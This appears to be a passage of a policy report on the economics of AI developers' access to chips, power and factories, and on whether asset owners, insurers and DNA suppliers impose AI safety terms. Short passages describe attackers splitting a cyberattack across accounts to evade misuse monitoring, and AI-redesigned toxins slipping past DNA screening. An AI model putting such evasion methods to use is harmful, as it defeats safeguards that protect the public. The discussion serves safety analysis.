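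Amazon's delivery network was expensive, but anyone with enough money can lease planes and hire drivers. Unlike a new delivery company, Amazon also had enough parcels of its own to fill a van in most cities from the first day.

### Comparing the contests

| Contest | Could the platform replace the asset? | Who lost more from delay? | Did the owners act together? | Did the platform control the customer? | Outcome |
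|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech and Lilly | Only slowly | Genentech | No | No | Lilly kept most of the money from insulin |
| Apple and the carriers | No, but it could choose among carriers | Apple before launch; afterwards, carriers without the iPhone | No | Mostly | Apple set the main terms |
| Netflix and Comcast | No | Netflix | No | Partly | Netflix paid |
| Google and the carmakers | Partly, through drivers' phones | Probably the carmakers | Yes | Partly | Carmakers kept an alternative, but many used Google |
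| Amazon and the carriers | Yes, over about nine years | Amazon at Christmas; otherwise neither | No | Yes | Amazon replaced most of their work |

Control of the customer is the explanation that best fits the results. Shoppers went to Amazon and didn't care which company delivered their orders. People changed carriers to get an iPhone. But Genentech had no way to reach doctors, who already prescribed Lilly's insulin.

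Netflix had to pay Comcast even though its subscribers had chosen it, paid it directly and would have complained loudly if it had disappeared. The carriers Apple dealt with competed for the same customers across the country, but many of Comcast's customers had no other provider to switch to. Comcast didn't need the other cable companies to join it in demanding payment, because each already had its own territory.

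The carmakers were the only owners in the five contests to act together, but they gained less than you'd expect from a joint effort. They paid a good deal of money and got a fallback, which is useful but much less than control of the dashboard.

Five cases can't establish a rule. Even if the four questions had only yes or no answers, there would be 16 possible combinations, and five contests can cover at most five of them. The scores are also judgements made with knowledge of how each contest ended. And these contests are famous partly because the technology companies became so successful, so a list of them would miss a phone maker that collapsed because no carrier would sell its product.

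With that caution, the comparison suggests that a developer that wants to own delivery vans, solar farms or ordinary factories can follow Amazon's example, because it can get most of what it needs with enough money and time. TSMC's position is closer to Comcast's. Developers have a direct relationship with their users, as Netflix did, but they have no other source for the most advanced chips.

### Buying a power company

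Alphabet has gone furthest in electricity. In December 2025 it agreed to buy Intersect, a company that builds power plants next to data centres, for $4.75 billion in cash plus Intersect's debts. The purchase closed on 10 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026).

Alphabet (2025) said it would acquire Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of projects in development or under construction. The deal excluded Intersect's operating plants in Texas and all its California assets, which stayed with other investors in a separate company. Alphabet was mainly buying the ability to build power plants, and would still have to pay for their construction.

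Google had been Intersect's partner since December 2024 and already owned a minority stake. Avoiding hold-up is a plausible reason for buying the rest, because a power plant next to a single data centre is a cospecialised asset, and putting both under one owner removes the need to bargain.

The first joint site is in Haskell County, Texas. Power Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* reported that the site's solar plant, Quantum, would start operating in June 2026, about 18 months after the partnership began. Google had only recently broken ground on the data centre next to it, so the electricity was expected to be ready before the computers, which is unusual.

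Quantum has 640 megawatts of solar panels, and its batteries hold 1.3 gigawatt-hours. Solar panels in Texas average perhaps 25% to 30% of their maximum output over a year, so Quantum should average between 160 and 190 megawatts. Full batteries could run a 100-megawatt data centre for 13 hours, which is enough for a night but not for several cloudy days.

The second site, Meitner, is larger. Intersect (2026) promised more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and batteries, with on-site gas-fired generation as backup. The four planned buildings will need up to 840 megawatts, according to Industrial Info's *Google, Intersect Power Highlight Meitner Energy Center in Texas*.

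Exactly one gigawatt of wind and solar running at an average of 40% of capacity would supply 400 megawatts, less than half of 840 megawatts. Counting batteries toward that gigawatt would make the shortfall bigger, because they only store electricity. Yet Intersect says clean energy will provide most of the site's power from the first day. Either the buildings will usually use much less than 840 megawatts, or Google will have to build or buy much more clean power. Google hasn't given a date for Meitner to start operating.

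### What Google still buys from others

Google kept signing contracts with other power companies after it agreed to buy Intersect. Power Magazine lists four between January and May 2026, with Clearway, TotalEnergies, Sunraycer and Linea, totaling about 3 gigawatts. In July, Google agreed to back an Arkansas solar project with 2.5 gigawatts of generation, targeted for completion in 2029 (Johnson 2026, *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*).

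Solar farms are relatively easy to build, but power that runs day and night is harder to find. Analysts took Google's next geothermal deal, with the energy company Fervo, as a sign of this scarcity. The financial firm William Blair warned that the technology was still new at this scale and that grid connections could cause delays (DiGangi, 2026, *Fervo-Google geothermal deal underscores baseload power scarcity, analysts say*).

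Google also still buys power from regulated utilities. It has agreed to special tariffs in several states and has contracts with five utilities that let it reduce or move up to a gigawatt of its demand when the grid is under strain.

Owning Intersect should still help Google bargain, but only while Intersect has spare capacity. Suppose Intersect can supply power for $50 a megawatt-hour and another company asks for $70. If Intersect has a suitable site and available staff, Google can refuse to pay much more than $50. If Google needs 3 gigawatts and Intersect is fully occupied building one of them, Google has to buy the other two elsewhere at whatever price it can get.

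xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found a faster route. It opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 and brought in mobile gas turbines because the grid connection couldn't supply enough power in time. Renting equipment took months instead of years. But xAI still needed the companies that owned the turbines, a gas supplier and the county health department, which in July 2025 gave it a permit for 15 turbines. Environmental groups had complained that it was already running many more without one.

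### Designing chips

Designing a chip removes a different supplier from the chain. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a processor it developed with the chip company Broadcom for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't design it for training, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and others.

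OpenAI says the chip design took nine months from its start to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. It used its own models to speed up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) counted about 16 months, starting from when the first team members were hired in the middle of 2024. OpenAI planned to install a limited number of chips by the end of 2026 and more in 2027. On that schedule, going from the first hires to a small supply of chips would take about two and a half years, even with help from very capable AI.

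The chip itself seems good. In OpenAI's tests, it beat Nvidia's processors at running several open-weight models. Shan and colleagues, who ran their own tests in OpenAI's laboratory, also called it industry-leading, which is unusual for a company's first attempt.

OpenAI still depends on other companies to make Jalapeño. TSMC manufactures the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into a manufacturable chip and supplies the networking, while Celestica provides boards and racks. Other companies supply the memory. Microsoft may end up owning many of the finished chips, since The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reported that it was expected to buy 40% of them. OpenAI says it has no plans to offer the chip to others, which is consistent with that report if Microsoft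 installs the chips in data centres that it runs for OpenAI.

Suppose a processor needs 5 worth of manufacturing from TSMC and 15 worth of memory and other parts. Nvidia sells it for 80, but with Broadcom's help OpenAI can get a similar one for 40. The 40 that OpenAI saves on each processor comes entirely out of the chip designer's profit, because TSMC and the memory maker are still paid the same amount.

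TSMC may even gain when AI developers design their own chips. If Nvidia were the only buyer of advanced AI wafers, it could bargain hard with TSMC. But Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI now all have designs that need the same production lines, and Axios reported in August that Anthropic had confirmed plans for a chip-design team. With more buyers for the same wafers, TSMC can replace any one of them more easily. A developer that designs its own chip depends less on Nvidia but has to compete with other buyers for TSMC's capacity.

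The design can still help OpenAI negotiate with Nvidia. A chip that already runs ChatGPT gives OpenAI a fallback during a dispute, so Nvidia can't count on OpenAI running out of computing power. Anthropic has a similar fallback without a chip of its own. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and signed a deal in April with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027. Moving work among the three doesn't free Anthropic from TSMC either, because TSMC makes advanced chips for all of them.

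### Paying for a second chipmaker

To put pressure on TSMC, buyers need another company that can make chips as good. In practice, that means Samsung or Intel.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued for this in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. TSMC hardly increased its spending on plants in the years after 2021, even after ChatGPT appeared, and this is a large part of why chips are scarce now. It planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, but a new plant takes two to three years to build. Wei told investors that the spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

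Caution makes sense for TSMC because it bears the cost of any excess plants, and Wei said that careless investment would be "a big disaster". If TSMC builds too few, it misses some sales, but the cloud companies lose much more because they lack chips to rent out.

Suppose a new plant would earn TSMC 10 if demand for AI holds up and lose it 20 if demand collapses, and there is a 60% chance that demand holds up. TSMC would lose 2 on average, so it doesn't build. If the plant would also bring TSMC's buyers 30 when demand holds up, TSMC and its buyers together would gain 16 on average.

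Thompson thinks only competition will persuade TSMC to take more risk, because it would fear losing customers to a rival. Take-or-pay contracts like Micron's are another solution, because they would cover TSMC's losses if demand collapsed. In the example, a guarantee that pays TSMC 5 after a collapse would be enough for it to break even, and would cost the buyers 2 on average. That looks much cheaper than rescuing Intel. But although it would solve the shortage, it wouldn't improve the buyers' bargaining position, because they would still depend on TSMC as much as before.

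Using a second chipmaker is risky because a chip made on an unfamiliar process may be slower or arrive late. Thompson points out that manufacturing the processor is a small part of the cost of a whole system, so it rarely makes sense for a company to risk its product to save a little on wafers.

The company that takes this risk also helps its competitors. If one developer spends 30 to turn Intel into a serious rival to TSMC, and this is worth 10 to each of five developers, the five together gain a net 20 but the one that paid loses 20, so each would prefer that another developer pay.

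Buying shares in the supplier is one way around this, because an investor profits if the supplier recovers. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the US government took a stake of about 10%. But Intel needs orders more than shareholders, and Nvidia didn't promise to have Intel make its AI processors.

### Samsung and Intel so far

In July 2025 Tesla placed one of the largest orders, a $16.5 billion contract running to 2033 for Samsung to make Tesla's AI chips in Texas.

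OpenAI has said less about its plans. In September 2026 the head of its Korean office, Harrison Kim, spoke of "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation chips, but gave no details. Samsung wouldn't confirm this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* took Kim's remark to mean that OpenAI would use Samsung alongside TSMC. Anthropic has reportedly held talks with Samsung too.

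Samsung may not be able to offer AI developers much. Its chipmaking business for outside customers has been losing money, yet *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out* (Hsiao, 2026) described it as short of capacity. A second supplier with a full factory can take an order from OpenAI only by building more capacity or turning away another customer, and it has no reason to offer a low price in either case.

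Intel has more spare capacity but weaker results. In October it reported that it had cut the cost of making chips on 18A, its newest process in production, by 40%. Its manufacturing business still lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, and its work for outside customers was unfinished (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Its next process, 14A, should begin high-volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*).

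A second supplier might not lower prices even if it succeeds. Li (2026) reported in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* that when TSMC planned its increases for 2027, the industry discussed whether Intel could now charge more too. While chips are scarce, Intel can fill its plants at close to TSMC's price. Developers would still get more chips, which many of them want more than a discount.

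### Musk's chip plant

Two of Elon Musk's companies, Tesla and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are planning their own chip plant, called Terafab, in Grimes County, Texas. They will spend $16.8 billion at first and plan more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026).

The initial sum works out at $168 per square foot, which might pay for a warehouse but not for a building full of chipmaking machines. It is also less than a third of what TSMC planned to spend in 2026 alone, so the companies will need far more money to finish the factory.

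Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reported that Musk is aiming for volume production in 2028 and has called the schedule "very aggressive". The eventual goal is to produce enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power. That is about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States, so a plant that met the goal would quickly run into a shortage of power rather than chips.

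Terafab won't make Musk's companies independent of other chipmakers. Mujtaba reports in *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel's Foundry Business* that Terafab plans to use Intel's 14A process and that Intel's chief executive has confirmed the partnership. If 14A is late, Terafab will probably be late too. Terafab will also need ASML's machines, as every advanced chip plant does.

This could still change the bargaining. Intel badly needs a large outside customer for 14A, and Musk's companies need a process they can't develop themselves in two years. Intel's need should get them better terms than they could expect from TSMC, but once they have built a plant around Intel's process, they'll find it very hard to leave.

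### Buying manufacturers

Developers and their investors have shown less interest in buying ordinary manufacturers. The clearest example is SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, which agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering company, for about $5.4 billion. SoftBank expected to complete the purchase in the second half of 2026 or slightly earlier. It would then own a major maker of factory robots, but ABB's customers would still own the factories where the robots work and most of the records of what happens there.

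Prometheus, a company backed by Jeff Bezos, is developing what it calls an "artificial general engineer" to design physical products. It raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026). The amount raised is more than twice the price of ABB's robotics business, so Prometheus could afford to buy a sizeable manufacturer.

Frontier developers could afford it even more easily. At Anthropic's valuation in May, 1% of its shares were worth nearly $10 billion. Developers have probably avoided buying factories because they would gain little from owning them. Factory owners compete with each other, so a developer can get what it needs from one of them for much less than it would cost to buy the company.

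Buying one manufacturer can also drive away others as customers. A developer that owned a carmaker could train freely on all of its production records, but other carmakers would be reluctant to let that developer's robots into their plants. Suppose each carmaker brings a developer a profit of 5 a year, and owning one would add 12. If three others left because of the purchase, the developer would lose 15, more than it gained. xAI already has this problem to some extent, since Tesla's competitors have a reason to buy their AI from someone else.

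The owners with the most bargaining power are much harder to buy. TSMC is so profitable that no AI developer except perhaps Google could afford it, and Taiwan's government would almost certainly block a sale. Regulated utilities are cheaper, but a new owner would need regulators' approval and would still have to serve everyone else at regulated prices. Developers can therefore mostly buy only the assets they could have rented on good terms anyway.

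### Cost, time and what remains

| Project | Cost | Time to operation | What others still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google buys Intersect | $4.75 billion plus debt, and the cost of building | First solar plant due in June 2026; no date for Meitner | Turbines, grid connections and much of Google's electricity |
| xAI installs gas turbines in Memphis | Undisclosed | Months | Turbine rental, gas supply and permits |
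| OpenAI designs Jalapeño | Undisclosed | About two and a half years to a limited supply | Manufacturing, memory, Broadcom's work and chips for training |
| OpenAI works with Samsung | Undisclosed | No date | Samsung's production lines and memory |
| SpaceX and Tesla build Terafab | $16.8 billion at first | 2028, on an aggressive schedule | Intel's process, ASML's machines and memory |
| SoftBank buys ABB's robotics business | About $5.4 billion | About a year to complete the purchase | Customers' factories and data |

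The chip projects could start producing just as other suppliers expand. Intel's 14A process and Terafab are both due to reach volume production in 2028. Wei expects TSMC's capacity to rise significantly in 2028 and 2029, and Micron expects memory supply to improve from 2028. If demand keeps growing quickly, buyers will need all of these plants. If it slows, there will be too many plants and their owners will have to compete for orders. Developers would then get much better terms, including those that had not paid for the new plants, and an extra plant would be worth least at that point.

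## Whether asset owners use their power for safety

Owners of the scarcest assets have obtained high prices, large deposits and multi-year contracts. They could also ask for safety terms, such as an independent test of each model before it runs on their machines. Some people expect many owners to do so because their own plants are at risk. A carmaker pays for much of the damage if a faulty model makes its robots injure staff or wreck the paint shop, so it will want evidence that the model is safe. People who hold this view often cite steam boilers and electrical goods, for which insurers and a testing laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories, set safety norms before most governments did.

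The opposing view is that owners will sell to anyone who can pay. A chipmaker that insists on a safety test may lose the order to one that doesn't, and most of the benefit of a safer model goes to people outside the contract.

### What a safety term is worth to an owner

Suppose a safety term costs the owner 40 in lost sales and averts harm of 1,000. The owner gains from the term only if it would bear more than 4% of that harm. An owner that would bear 1% saves 10, so it declines the term, while one that would bear 6% saves 60 and insists on it. Whatever the owner's share, the term is worth far more to society than it costs.

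The developer could pay a reluctant owner to accept a safety term. But a developer that would gain enough from a precaution to pay for it would probably take the precaution without being asked.

An owner's share of the harm tends to fall as the harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it has. The table compares two safety terms for an owner worth 10,000, one that makes an explosion at its plant less likely and one that makes a catastrophe in the outside world less likely.

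| | Explosion at the plant | Catastrophe outside |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm if it happens | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Owner's loss if it happens | 600 | 10,000 |
| Reduction in its probability | 10 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected harm averted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Value of the term to the owner | 60 | 10 |
| Cost of the term to the owner | 40 | 40 |

The two terms prevent the same expected harm, but the owner insists only on the one that protects its plant. If most owners think this way, they will guard against damage to their own operations and neglect wider catastrophes.

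Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from accidents that harm other people. Buyers can punish a seller of dangerous products by buying elsewhere, which adds to the pressure from liability law. Outsiders can't do that, and a company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one.

### Boilers and electrical goods

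In the 1850s, a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost once every four days, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Factory operators stood to lose their plants, yet most simply assumed that their boilers would explode and kill a worker or two. Injured workers rarely won damages from their employers at the time, so workers bore much of the harm.

A group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, began discussing boiler explosions in 1857, and Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) opened in 1866. HSB inspected the boilers it insured, and its magazine, *The Locomotive*, listed 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale among the defects found in 1915. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an early actuarial paper, reported that inspections reduced claims relative to premiums, and warned that saving money on inspections could increase claims by much more.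 HSB says its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers.

In America, the pressure came more from a company that had to pay for explosions than from the factories where they happened. British and German owners did more themselves. In the 1850s, Manchester mill owners and engineers formed an association to inspect boilers. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim in 1865, about twenty local boiler owners set up an inspection society. German states later excused members of such societies from government inspection, which gave other owners a reason to join. Today's TÜV companies, which test machines and other products, grew out of these societies.

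Fire insurers had a similar interest in electricity because they paid for fires caused by faulty wiring. In 1893 they sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year, with money from insurers, Merrill started the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers and building inspectors could see from its label that a product had passed a test, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to submit their goods.

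Some of these private norms later became law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, cites a US workplace rule requiring employers to use approved electrical equipment as its listing or label specifies. In much of the United States, a utility also won't connect a new building until an inspector has approved the wiring.

Optimists hope asset owners will impose a condition much like that on AI developers. But an inspector can check wiring in an afternoon, and local law usually requires the inspection. Boiler insurers also had many accidents to learn from. With an explosion every four days, or about 90 a year, HSB could find out which defects mattered. A company that insured against an AI catastrophe would have no such record.

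### What insurers have done about AI

Insurance can make policyholders less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Insurers try to offset this by inspecting customers, making them pay part of each loss, charging riskier ones more and refusing to insure the riskiest. But Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to meet formal requirements instead of improving safety.

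Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could still make frontier developers more careful, especially about catastrophes. Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would jointly own one specialised insurer, so each would help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to watch the others. The law would also stop a developer from using an insurer it owned alone, because the risk would stay with the developer. Trout doesn't expect any of this to happen without government intervention.

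So far many insurers have tried to limit what they might have to pay. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. HSB says these can leave a business without cover under its general liability policy. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers were retreating from AI cover as the risk of multibillion-dollar claims grew (cited in *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

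HSB now sells the missing cover through other insurers, mainly to small businesses. The policy covers injuries and property damage, but the examples in HSB's March 2026 announcement are a defamatory blog post and a marketing brochure that uses someone else's work. Such cover is very different from insuring a frontier developer against catastrophe.

Excluding AI from a plant owner's insurance may make the owner more careful. In the earlier example, if the exclusion raises the owner's share of the harm from 1% to 6%, the owner changes its mind and insists on the safety term. But the exclusion also leaves the insurer with little reason to test the model on the owner's behalf, and a small manufacturer can't easily test it alone.

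### Machines and control systems

Plant owners have long had safety rules for dangerous machines. Robot makers and their large customers help write ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It covers things such as guards, emergency stops and how a robot should behave near people. An engineer who follows it assumes that the controller may fail and limits the damage. This works whether the controller runs a simple program or a frontier model, and the engineer doesn't need to know how the model was trained.

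In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. They advised operators of power plants, water systems and factories to keep people responsible for safety decisions, plan for the AI to fail, and ask suppliers how their products use AI. An operator could write that advice into a contract, but doing so would mainly protect the operator's own site.

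Some owners have helped a frontier developer write safety rules. Anthropic and Janelia, an American biology research campus, began work on the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate laboratory and factory devices. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, the standard records how a device works and how an AI may safely use it, for example by limiting a robot arm's speed and angles.

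Neither side needed to threaten the other to get this, because the laboratory doesn't want a broken microscope and Anthropic wants more laboratories to use its models. The standard should also save time, since connecting a facility's equipment usually takes weeks or months. Safety terms like these are the easiest to get because they burden the seller very little or even help it sell more.

An owner also has to keep track of the rules it gives an AI agent. Hydari and Muzaffar warn about "rule debt", which builds up when people put operating rules into an agent's instructions and nobody records, tests or updates them. For example, a supervisor might tell an agent never to open a valve above 80 degrees, and the rule could disappear when someone rewrites the instructions.

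The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, advised companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and to ensure that an authorised person can always stop it in the middle of a task. A factory that took this advice would limit the model's access and be able to stop it, but this would not prevent the developer from selling the same model to a company that had no way to stop it.

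### The companies that make DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA are the best counterexample to the prediction that owners neglect wider catastrophe. A customer sends them a genetic sequence and they make the physical molecule. Since 2009, many of the largest have belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with databases of dangerous organisms and verify customers' identities. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of world capacity.

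A DNA synthesis company has reasons to screen orders even though it would bear only a tiny fraction of a pandemic's total harm. Weighing that fraction against the money and orders it loses by screening would favor not screening. But the company would get much of the blame for a pandemic if it had made the dangerous material itself. It can also check most orders with software. And because its largest competitors follow the same protocol, it loses fewer customers than it would if it were the only one screening.

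DNA suppliers' screening of orders has large gaps. In 2023 a team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with DNA companies to improve the software.

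Companies that make DNA can limit some of the damage from a badly tested AI model by refusing dangerous orders, because someone who uses a model to design a virus still needs a company or a machine to make the DNA. They can do this without any influence over the developer. A chipmaker, however, supplies general-purpose equipment and can't tell from an order for processors whether the buyer will use them recklessly.

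### Industrial companies and the EU AI Act

In Europe, several of the largest industrial companies campaigned for looser AI laws. If owners wanted stricter AI safety norms, you'd expect some of them to support strict laws, which would bind their competitors too.

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Siemens registered its interest in an "innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act in June 2024, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des EU AI Act* (2026). In February 2026 the Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked for a two-year delay to all the high-risk duties. It said companies would depend on as many as 35 technical standards, each of which typically took at least a year to put into practice (BDI, 2026).

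Siemens then threatened to invest elsewhere. Chief executive Roland Busch said in April that most of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). Busch objected to treating machine data like personal data and to adding new oversight where machinery law already applied. Siemens was using its bargaining power as an asset owner to press a government for fewer rules.

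Shortly before the final negotiations, the chief executives of seven companies signed an open letter calling for much simpler digital rules. The companies included ASML, Siemens, Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, in which ASML owns a stake. The TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, took the opposite position, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. It warned that separate rules for each sector would create gaps and a patchwork of requirements. Its members earn money from testing, so they have a commercial interest in stricter rules, as the boiler insurers did.

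EU negotiators agreed to change the law on 7 May. The deal gave industry part of what it wanted:

- The high-risk duties will apply to AI in regulated products from August 2028, a year later than in the original law. Those for sensitive uses such as hiring start in December 2027, a delay of 16 months.
- Machinery moved to the part of the Act under which regulators write AI requirements into a product's own safety law.
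- Medical devices, which industry groups also wanted to move, stayed where they were.

In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE called the machinery change a major win and estimated that it would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, manufacturers should no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

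The law moves most of the protection instead of removing it, though some reports called this an exemption. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) requires the European Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation and to keep a consistent level of protection. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the article reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. How strict they are will depend on what the Commission writes, which the European Parliament or the Council can block.

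The lobbying is therefore weaker evidence against owners than it first appears. A company can want safe machines and still object to proving their safety twice, and the machinery change doesn't affect the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. But the lobbying does count against the idea that industrial companies will lead a campaign for stricter AI norms. Soon after the deal, the Commission appointed Siemens's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as its unpaid envoy for industrial AI. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reported that critics objected to the appointment because Siemens had lobbied so hard against the rules.

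### The condition Anthropic set for its customers

In one prominent case, a frontier developer imposed a safety condition on its customers. Many businesses insist on zero data retention, meaning the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required at least 30 days of retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, customers who wanted zero retention could keep using older models.

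Anthropic's reason for the rule was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker with a stolen password might split a cyberattack into small tasks and spread them over several accounts, so that each request looks harmless. Dinneen and Vagle saw the rule as a sign that a developer with an unmatched model can change its data terms. The rule could serve a real safety purpose and still show how much power Anthropic had.

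The rule lasted about twelve weeks in its original form. In September, Anthropic announced a system it had designed with more than 100 customers, including banks and manufacturers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software still checks for signs of misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the new Fable 5.1 cost the same as Fable 5.

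Competition may have helped the customers. The Stack noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so a bank that disliked Anthropic's rule could go to OpenAI instead. A developer that sets a safety condition alone risks losing customers to competitors, as a chipmaker would.

The new system should work well against outsiders with stolen passwords, because the customer wants to catch them too. It is weaker if the customer misuses the model, because the customer's own staff receive the warnings. Anthropic also accepted a gap until the new system is ready. In the meantime, the November version of its *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention for internal work, though Anthropic still screens requests as they arrive and can withdraw the option.

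The customers had enough bargaining power to change a frontier developer's safety rule, and they used it to protect their own data. This fits the prediction about owners quite well, though the best-known participants were banks rather than factories.

### Safety terms in supply contracts

No chip, power or factory contract is publicly known to make supply depend on a developer's safety practices. Micron's published terms cover price, volume and deposits. AEP Ohio's tariff is almost entirely about electricity. Google, Apptronik and Mercedes haven't published their agreement. Most such contracts are secret, so one could include a safety term without outsiders knowing.

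The closest case to an asset owner using its power for safety came in May 2026, when Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the Colossus 1 supercomputer in Memphis, which has about 220,000 Nvidia processors. Musk wrote online that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the press release didn't mention this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

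Musk said SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make AI good for humanity. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. SpaceX develops Grok, which competes with Anthropic's models, so it would be hard to tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

SpaceX may be able to cut Anthropic off without a safety clause. According to its stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Musk later described a minimum term of 180 days followed by the 90-day notice period. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* explained the short term as a way for SpaceX to take back computing power if it needed more for Grok.

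A right to reclaim the computers for safety reasons would matter mainly in an emergency, when 90 days is too long to wait. Reclaiming them would cost SpaceX up to $1.25 billion a month until it found another use for them. SpaceX would probably find one quickly while computing power is scarce, which makes its threat to reclaim them more credible than a utility's threat to abandon a dedicated substation.

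### When owners may refuse together

A safety term costs an owner less if its competitors demand the same one. Suppose five chipmakers would each bear 1% of the harm in the earlier example. If only one insists on the term, it loses 40, mostly because the developer buys elsewhere. If all five insist, the developer has no other supplier, and the cost to each might fall to 5. Each gains 10 from the term, so all five would now want it.

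Competition law makes it hard for asset owners to refuse a developer jointly. American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, but an agreement among competitors to refuse to serve a customer can be an illegal boycott. The legal risk is greatest when the companies control something the customer can't get elsewhere, which is also when their refusal would be most effective. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would attract particular suspicion, since Samsung and the predecessor of SK Hynix both pleaded guilty to fixing memory prices in the 2000s.

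Under US antitrust law, a safety motive doesn't by itself justify companies or professionals restricting competition together. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In a 1961 case that is closer to AI, Radiant Burners, a heater manufacturer, complained that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for its heaters because a trade association had refused to approve them. It said that the association's tests weren't objective and that Radiant's competitors influenced them. The Court ruled that the complaint, if true, described an antitrust violation.

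Owners would face less antitrust risk if an independent body published an objective test that any developer could take, and each owner decided for itself whether to require it. They would still need to keep competitors from controlling the test. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative.

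European law also restricts such agreements but allows some that benefit consumers, if they go no further than necessary and leave enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine manufacturers agree to stop making and importing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. Chipmakers could try a similar argument for a safety test, but the harm that testing an AI model would prevent is much harder to measure than a washing machine's electricity use.

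A law requiring the test would avoid most of these problems, because owners wouldn't need to agree among themselves. American competition law also generally protects companies that lobby the government together, so chipmakers and utilities could jointly ask Congress to require safety tests for every frontier developer. Under such a law, none of them would lose orders to a less careful competitor.

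## Whether physical scarcity slows reckless deployment

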